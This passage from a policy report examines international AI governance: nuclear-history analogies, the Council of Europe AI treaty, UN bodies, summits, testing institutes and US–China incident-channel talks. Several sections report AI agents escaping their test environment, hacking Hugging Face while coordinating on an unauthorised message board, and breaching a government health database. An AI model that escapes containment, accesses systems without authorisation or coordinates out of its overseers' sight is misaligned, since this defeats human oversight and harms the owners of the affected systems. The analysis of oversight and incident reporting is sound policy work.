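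A catastrophe isn't strictly necessary either. The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed people, but governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before anyone could identify large numbers of victims. No single disaster prompted the High Seas Treaty. Chesterman's claim could accommodate the ozone case if the hole counted as a crisis, but the claim would exclude very little if a frightening scientific paper were enough to qualify.

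The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that a shock can speed up the last stages of an agreement when the danger is common to the main states and someone has already done the drafting. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents met both conditions. Fallout from Chernobyl reached countries in both Cold War alliances, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, so negotiators had a text to work from. Planning for the UN Charter was similarly far along when the Second World War ended.

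The type of shock also matters. Chernobyl showed every government a danger and gave none of them an advantage. Hiroshima showed both the danger of the bomb and the enormous advantage of having it, and the Soviet Union hurried to build one. Covid-19 set countries with vaccines against countries without. An AI accident that hurt its own developer's country might push rivals towards an agreement to warn each other of accidents. If one government used AI to disable another's defences, the most likely response would be a faster race to develop AI.

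All this adds to the case for drafting treaties early and gives governments little reason to count on a disaster to produce one. With some dangers, the first catastrophe might also come when it is already too late to act.

### How AI researchers use nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reviewed 43 studies. Each concerns the early years of nuclear technology, the strategy of rival powers, international institutions, or the safety rules for nuclear power plants.

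Researchers who study these cases often reach conflicting conclusions. Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the Second World War, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that a secretive AI developer's rivals would also stay close behind, so the developer would have little time for safety work if it left that work until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by damaging the trust states need to cooperate.

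Many researchers doubt that inspectors could monitor software as they monitor uranium. Baker is more optimistic and argues that verification could become no harder than problems arms control has handled before, if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but warn that chips give off no radiation to detect and that anyone can copy a trained model once it leaks.

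Critics object to the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster, and people disagree about its dangers far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. These differences are a serious problem for proposals to copy the IAEA, the most popular model for an AI agency.

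Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the analogy for purposes that do not need close similarity. They draw on it for concepts that describe rivalry, such as deterrence, and for warnings about approaches that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because American officials once seriously proposed putting a whole technology under international control.

The reply works well for concepts and warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues can learn from the Baruch Plan without believing that software is like uranium. The reply is weaker for radical proposals, since international control is no more likely to succeed just because officials once proposed it. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour researchers who found the comparison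 useful, so the review is not a fair test of the comparison's usefulness.

### Famous cases are not a random sample

Several of the researchers Hatz reviews acknowledge limits in their own work. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early nuclear era is a single case and that the record of it may be biased. Ord adds that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

A larger collection of famous cases would have a different weakness, because people remember agreements that succeeded or failed spectacularly. Suppose we list twenty great international institutions and find that ten followed a catastrophe. The table shows two invented worlds, each with a hundred serious problems, in which we would find this.

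| | Problems with a catastrophe | Of these, led to an institution | Problems without one | Of these, led to an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 10 (12.5%) |
| World B | 60 | 10 (17%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

A catastrophe makes an institution four times as likely in world A and less likely in world B. A researcher who studied only the twenty institutions could not tell which world they came from, because the difference lies in the problems for which states built nothing. The four main cases here have a similar bias, because writers on AI chose them for being dramatic and well documented, and because they seemed instructive.

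Individual cases are still good evidence of what is possible. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can accept binding limits before a disaster and can let others tighten those limits without a new ratification, though not how often they would do so.

To estimate that, researchers would need a list of every technology for which governments seriously proposed international limits, including those few people remember. Human cloning would be on it, because France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. States could not agree on whether to ban cloning for medical research as well, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by a divided vote.

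## The record so far: AI bodies open to many states

States have already gone further on AI than they did on human cloning, at least on paper. Since 2024 they have opened a treaty for signature, created a scientific panel and a regular forum at the United Nations, and discussed frontier AI in the Security Council. These efforts have produced meetings, reports and signatures, but there is hardly any evidence yet on whether any government or company behaves differently because of them.

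### A treaty on AI and human rights

The first treaty devoted to AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on AI, deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces the treaty to May 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The study came out in December 2020. A negotiating committee held its first plenary session in April 2022 and its tenth in March 2024. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September.

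The talks took 23 months, close to the median of 21 for successful trade negotiations, which usually have far fewer parties. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the talks included the EU, eleven non-member states (among them the United States and Japan), and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. China did not take part. The preparation beforehand lasted almost three years, again longer than the talks themselves.

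OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the first plenary session, so the negotiators started work before most people had used a general-purpose AI system. The text still applies to newer systems because its terms are broad. The treaty defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers both a credit-scoring program from 2019 and an AI agent from 2026.

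Stoyanova reports that the feasibility study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first two are standard reasons for choosing a framework when a technology is changing quickly, and they also help explain why the resulting convention is undemanding.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) promise to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect privacy, equal treatment and human dignity when people build or use AI. A party can therefore comply by keeping laws it already has. Parties must assess risks, give people a way to complain about violations of their rights, and seek to let people know when they are dealing with a machine. Each party appoints its own overseers and decides whether to ban any uses of AI. Parties settle disputes by negotiation,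 and the treaty has no inspectors or penalties. It sets loose common standards and provides for some sharing of information.

An amendment to the AI treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could hold it up indefinitely. This rule is much stricter than the Montreal Protocol's, which lets a two-thirds vote tighten a limit for everyone. The parties can supplement the AI treaty with additional agreements, but each would need its own negotiation.

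### Companies, national security and research

Each party must apply the treaty in full to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other private activity, it must formally declare whether it will apply the same principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, such measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation.

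Suppose banks in two countries use the same AI system to decide on loans. One country could impose binding duties on its banks while the other issued voluntary guidance, and both could be complying with the treaty. The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act of 2024, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

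The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that protection weakened during the talks, notably because of the decision to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in confidence, and the published plenary documents do not show which states wanted the weaker protection. Private companies make nearly all frontier AI, so the treaty's most flexible part covers the developers who matter most here.

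The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to national security activities, a broader category, but those activities must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. To keep this exception narrow, the explanatory report states that the treaty still covers ordinary police work and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

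Critics doubt that the limits will hold. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at a European centre for non-profit law, who thinks the obligations are so broad and full of caveats that they may be hard to enforce. The article adds that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear scope makes the law less predictable. The objection is especially strong for frontier models, which governments increasingly regard as strategic assets.

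A third exemption, for research and development on systems not yet available for use, has had less attention but may matter more for frontier AI. It does not apply if the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test that its designers believe is isolated appears to qualify for the exemption until a breach like this occurs. Parties to the treaty should still exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

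### One ratification in two years

The treaty needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories, of which only the EU had ratified.

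The treaty is therefore not in force. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have bound anyone before February 2027, almost five years after the first negotiating session. It received one ratification in its first two years, compared with sixty for the High Seas Treaty.

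The count understates the treaty's reach, because the EU's ratification covers the territory of 27 countries. But none of them has signed separately, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. At least three of the remaining four ratifications must therefore come from the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and having so few eligible states makes the low threshold less helpful.

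The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party consents to inviting it. For now, the treaty does not cover either country's developers.

The treaty's effect on the EU is probably small as well. The EU intends to meet its duties towards private actors through the AI Act, which it adopted before the treaty opened for signature. In the terms used by Downs and colleagues, a treaty that requires only what a party already does has almost no depth. The treaty could change more in a country that has no AI law. Some governments may also adjust their laws before they ratify, as governments did in von Stein's study of the IMF, but nobody has yet shown that any have done so for this treaty.

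### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. They took eleven more months to settle the terms. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the August 2025 resolution that established both.

The panel has forty experts, whose job is to assess existing research for all governments. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States, which objected strongly, and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the panel "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI".

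The UN's AI panel published a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, five months after its members took up their posts. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report covered both risks and opportunities and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harms to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. In their view, the report shows an urgent need for guardrails. They are not neutral judges of the panel's success, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international AI panel to the UN.

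The panel's next publication, a thematic brief issued in September, is better evidence of what such a body can do quickly. It covered AI agents and the risk that they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the brief described the July attack on Hugging Face in detail, including the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate.

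The brief came about two months after the incident, whereas the panel took 22 months from the decision to create it to its first report. An existing body can respond within weeks to something nobody foresaw when states designed it, but states that create one only after an incident will have to wait while it is set up. Short briefs also avoid the problem with the *International AI Safety Report*, whose estimate of the pace of AI was out of date by about the time it appeared.

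However, METR had already explained what happened in an investigation published in August. Because the UN panel assesses existing research, it depends for its facts on companies and on evaluators whom companies let in. US opposition to the panel could matter here, since many leading developers are American and will feel little pressure from their own government to help. Without its own access, the panel can usefully spread knowledge to governments that lack experts, but it cannot discover much that a company prefers to keep private.

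### The Global Dialogue

The main advantage of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance over earlier efforts is that it is open to every UN member. A UN advisory body had found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (cited in Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue's first cycle. The Dialogue began in September 2025 and held months of consultations on several continents before meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On 8 September its co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, issued an 18-page summary. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and singled out the protection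 of children as a recurring theme.

The co-chairs write their summary on their own responsibility, so a government can welcome it without agreeing to anything in it. The institute expects the next co-chairs to go further and work towards "common understandings", though it thinks that including every country makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

At the Geneva session, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network to build expertise in poorer countries, and an initiative on transparency about AI's environmental effects. These may do a lot of good, but they mostly concern access to AI and its present harms, and none would check or limit a frontier model.

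The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, ten months after the first. In that time, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would grow between 2.7-fold and sevenfold, based on the two reported doubling times. A yearly two-day meeting could still agree on principles that outlast several generations of models, but it could respond to a new danger in time only if officials had authority to act between sessions. The work in those ten months may therefore matter more than the session itself.

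### The Security Council briefing

Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches did, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, during the debate, France, as president of the Security Council, held a briefing for ministers on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control.

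The French government argued that a safety problem belonged in a body concerned with peace and security because AI gives more people the expertise to cause harm with cyber, biological or chemical means. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said on behalf of the United States that talks among governments must not "drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, and a month later its government released the Xiong'an Vision, a document that, according to Mills, favours AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

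Kratsios's statement continues an earlier change in American policy. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, then voted against a similar one in 2025. Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The American objection is therefore not limited to a particular text or sponsor, and better drafting alone is unlikely to remove it.

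The drawbacks of China's position are easier to bear. By calling for UN rules, China gains goodwill from the many states that want a say, and it gives up little as long as the United States blocks those rules. China's support would be more convincing if it also offered to let outsiders test Chinese models.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can make decisions binding on every member state. But the United States and China both have a veto, so a binding decision on frontier AI would need both to agree. If they did, they could also act without the Council. The briefing produced an exchange of views but no decision.

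No universal body requires anyone to report an AI incident, though the United States and China have a narrow arrangement of their own. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The breach took place in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, the magazine Information Age reported in November 2026. A duty to notify the affected state within days, like the one for nuclear accidents, would have shortened that delay considerably.

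### A framework within a year

On 23 November, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent, credible oversight, ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he considered international oversight necessary for humanity to keep control of AI.

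The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's formal document, calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give every country some basic computing power. For many of the countries concerned, lack of access to AI is as pressing as the danger from it, and a framework that ignored this would have trouble winning their votes.

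A year is very short by the standards of these institutions. UN members spent eleven months on the terms of a purely advisory panel, and the Council of Europe's negotiators spent 23 months on a treaty that leaves most choices to its parties. States did write the nuclear accident convention in less than a year, but it covered one narrow duty and started from an existing draft. States could plausibly agree by November 2027 to a non-binding framework under which they would report serious incidents. A treaty in force by then with independent oversight of frontier developers would have no precedent in the cases examined so far.

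Missing the deadline would also have no automatic consequence. In that respect it resembles WHO's repeatedly postponed target for the pandemic annex more than the expiring American authority that hurried the Kennedy Round. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after his appeal, and his successor will have to decide whether to press for it. The Dialogue's session in May, about halfway through the year, is the obvious occasion to see whether governments have taken up the idea.

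### The vote of 25 November

Two days after the Bridgetown summit, UN members split over a much less ambitious Russian draft on AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, the text endorses the UN as a venue for talks on civilian AI and development and deals with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

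The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom regretted the lack of consensus.

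Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a win over Western resistance and said that AI must not be the monopoly of a few states or companies, according to the Russian broadcaster's report by Алешин (2026), *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries, though entitled to attend the second Dialogue, had no secure funding to take part.

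Many of the 57 opponents were evidently objecting to the sponsor, the wording or the procedure rather than to a UN role in AI. Only two states had voted against the scientific panel in February, nine months earlier, so at least 55 of the 57 had not opposed it. A year before the split vote, the same committee had passed a resolution on digital technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee*, 2025). That was a different text, but the result shows that such splits are not routine.

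The vote is still a warning. In 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted a China-led resolution on AI and development, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China-led resolution artificial intelligence passes United Nations General Assembly*. By late 2026 a general text on a similar subject won the support of only 41 per cent of UN members. That is enough to pass a non-binding resolution, which still has to go to the full Assembly. But it is a poor basis for the framework Guterres wants within a year, which needs the cooperation of the states that voted no.

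### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested putting its headquarters in that city. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and technical standards. It would thus aim to share information and perhaps set common standards, and distributing benefits would be a large part of its work.

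Such an organisation could involve Chinese developers, whom the Council of Europe's treaty does not reach. The United States would probably stay away, judging by its statements at the UN, which would leave American developers out. AI would then have what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in overall charge. This need not be harmful if each body includes states that the others do not. Incompatible testing standards would be a problem, however, because developers could choose the easier test and governments would have no shared basis for judging a model's safety.

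Which states pay for the organisation, and whether Chinese companies let its experts examine their strongest models before release, would be much better evidence of its worth than a headquarters or a founding ceremony.

### Looking for changed conduct

For each body, an effect would mean that someone acted differently from how they would have acted without it.

| Body | Time taken | Level of ambition | What would count as an effect |
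|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI | 23 months of talks, and not in force two years after opening | Loose common standards | A country makes or enforces a rule that it would otherwise not have had |
| UN scientific panel | 22 months from the decision to create it to its first report | Sharing information | A regulator or developer changes its safety tests because of a brief |
| Global Dialogue | 22 months from the same decision to its first session | Sharing information | States write a shared understanding into their own rules |
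| Security Council briefing | About two months after the Hugging Face incident | Sharing information | The Council takes a decision, or states start to report incidents sooner |

The panel's brief shows how hard such an effect is to find. Suppose that four of twelve frontier developers fully isolated their test agents before July 2026, and that nine do so by December. The five that changed might have reacted to the incident, to METR's investigation in August, or to the brief in September. All three happened within about ten weeks, and every developer could read about all of them, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. The brief could have caused anywhere from none to all five of the changes.

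A lack of visible effects would not prove that these bodies have failed. The panel published its first report five months ago and the Dialogue has met once, so a government that learned something in Geneva would not yet have had time to draft a law. But being new does not show that they will work later. Nor does meeting regularly, since Gray's zombie organisations did that too.

Researchers will have the best chance of measuring an effect with the Framework Convention, because countries will join at different times and some will stay out. They could record each signatory's AI rules now, before it ratifies, and compare later changes with those in similar countries that never signed. The treaty will also produce some self-reported evidence, because each party must report on its measures, including those that concern private companies, within two years of joining. If the treaty took effect in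 February 2027, the first reports would be due by February 2029.

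## The record so far: small groups, US–China talks and national measures

Smaller groups should be able to move faster than the United Nations, since fewer governments have to agree and the most reluctant can stay away. Since 2023, governments have tried to cooperate on AI through summits that began with 28 countries, a network whose ten members test AI models, the G7, and direct talks between the United States and China. Some have also acted alone.

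### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government announced an AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They reached this agreement within five months of the summit's announcement, but it required almost nothing of them. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

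Companies made the most demanding promise of the summit series at Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores them.

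France then hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government thought the text too vague on global governance and national security.

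Both countries rejoined the other signatories at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed a declaration mostly about access and development. Leading companies made new voluntary commitments there to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments are useful, especially for countries that English-language testing has served badly, but they would not prevent the release of a dangerous model.

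As the number of signatories tripled, the promises became easier to keep. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict, though four summits are too few to show that wider membership was the cause. The American government also changed during this period, and India had its own good reasons to put development first. The gap between summits grew from about six months to nine and then to twelve, while frontier AI was speeding up.

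### What companies did with their promises

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could check at least part of them. Most of the sixteen companies had published some kind of framework by the Paris summit, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Others were late. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft at the deadline, promised a revision within three months, and took about six.

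Reporting on individual models has been less reliable. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment, which Google denied. The commitments are worded loosely enough to support either position.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked an older set of promises more systematically. It scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about commitments made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and most companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. The method gives no credit for undisclosed measures, so a company with good but secret security would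 score badly, though a promise that outsiders cannot check still does little to reassure a rival government.

Companies have therefore mostly kept the promise to publish a framework. It is much harder to know whether they would keep the promise to stop, because outsiders rarely learn which models a company decided not to build, or why.

### The testing institutes and the G7

The network of national AI safety institutes is the best example of a small group that started work quickly. Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 declared their intention to cooperate, and the network first met six months later in San Francisco. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

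Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore had run a joint trial on one of Meta's Llama models by that first meeting. They learned that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if governments are to accept each other's tests. By July 2025 the network had completed two more exercises, the second on AI agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

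Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names drop the word "safety", but the technical work of comparing tests continued.

The network could start quickly because its members already had staff and no country had to ratify a treaty. Without a treaty, however, it has no power of its own. Its members depend largely on companies for early access to models, and a joint finding that a model is dangerous would not oblige any government to act.

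The G7 also started fast. Its members opened talks on AI at Hiroshima in May 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers by the end of October. It took another fifteen months to open a system for reporting on the code, even though the reports are not verified. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the system and publishes developers' answers to a questionnaire on how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The first twenty organisations had reported by April 2025.

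### How the United States and China came back to the table

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement and never held a second round. The one achievement came from the leaders themselves, who affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

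Chinese and American experts outside government kept talking. More than thirty participants met in Dubai in November 2025 for the thirteenth round of one unofficial series, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", questions to which officials would also need answers a year later.

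President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. The White House had confirmed the agreement only informally by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

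By late July the two governments were aiming for talks in September but had no date, agenda or list of participants. Quartz (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that Chinese officials expected to spend the next month deciding which ministries should take part. Much of the delay thus came from sorting out responsibilities within one government, and limiting talks to two parties does not shorten that process.

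The officials finally met in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

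Using the trade talks to discuss AI meant that the two governments did not have to set up a new forum, and that the officials handling AI could reach their presidents. But it also makes the AI dialogue more vulnerable to disputes over tariffs, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington that week. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China announced the same two steps, with the next round of talks to follow in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

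The agreement on a channel came about four months after the agreement to talk, much faster than the 42 months estimated earlier, from trade and investment data, for a treaty between two states. But the September agreement is much less than a treaty. The governments described it in separate statements and used different names for its subject. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The agreement took 34 months if the count starts with the first decision to talk, in November 2023.

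The US and Chinese governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither announced a similar document for AI incidents.

China wants the UN to remain the main channel for global AI governance. Guo said so when asked whether the new bilateral dialogue would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

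### Whether the November round took place

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the US–China talks due in November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met in the last days of November without announcing it.

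The presidents discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was not the working session their governments had promised. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The guardrails therefore cannot constrain either government yet.

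Bessent gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Xi's public remarks were more general. He called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same month, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The two governments have not published a common text, so Bessent's description is better evidence of what the American side wants than of what China has accepted.

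### A channel on paper

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November, more than six weeks after the agreement, Bessent still described the US–China incident channel as a plan. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, how soon a warning must follow, or what the other side should do when it receives one.

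A trade body from the same round of diplomacy shows how misleading an announcement can be. The White House declared in September that the new US–China Board of Trade had gone into operation. According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the board held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

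The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a stricter comparison. American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened 71 days later. At that pace, the AI channel would have opened in early December 2026. An annex to the 1963 agreement specified the circuits and equipment, so technicians knew what to build.

The hotline also worked without a precise threshold. Its founders reserved it for "time of emergency" and left leaders to judge what counted as an emergency. That may be enough when two presidents want to discuss a crisis both can see. A loose threshold is less suitable for AI incidents, where one government may know that an agent has escaped while the other may see only an unexplained intrusion in its networks. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without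 shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A numerical example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese electricity network, and Chinese officials at first consider an attack and an accident equally likely. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 10 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50 to 11 per cent. If no warning arrives, it rises:

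P(attack | no warning) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

Once both sides rely on a warning channel, silence becomes alarming. If an American official sends no warning because an incident seems too minor, a confrontation could become more likely than if the channel had never existed. The benefit of a warning also depends on trust. If Chinese officials thought that the United States would send false warnings after 60 per cent of its attacks, a warning would lower their estimate of the probability of an attack only to 43 per cent.

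Chinese commentators seem well aware of the gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, an account close to Chinese state media, attributed September's lack of detail to a shortage of time and listed what November should settle: a shared definition of "major risk", which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item would be the hardest, since it would make voluntary reporting an obligation. Bessent's expected agenda included pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions, but the Chinese foreign ministry's public summary did not mention either.

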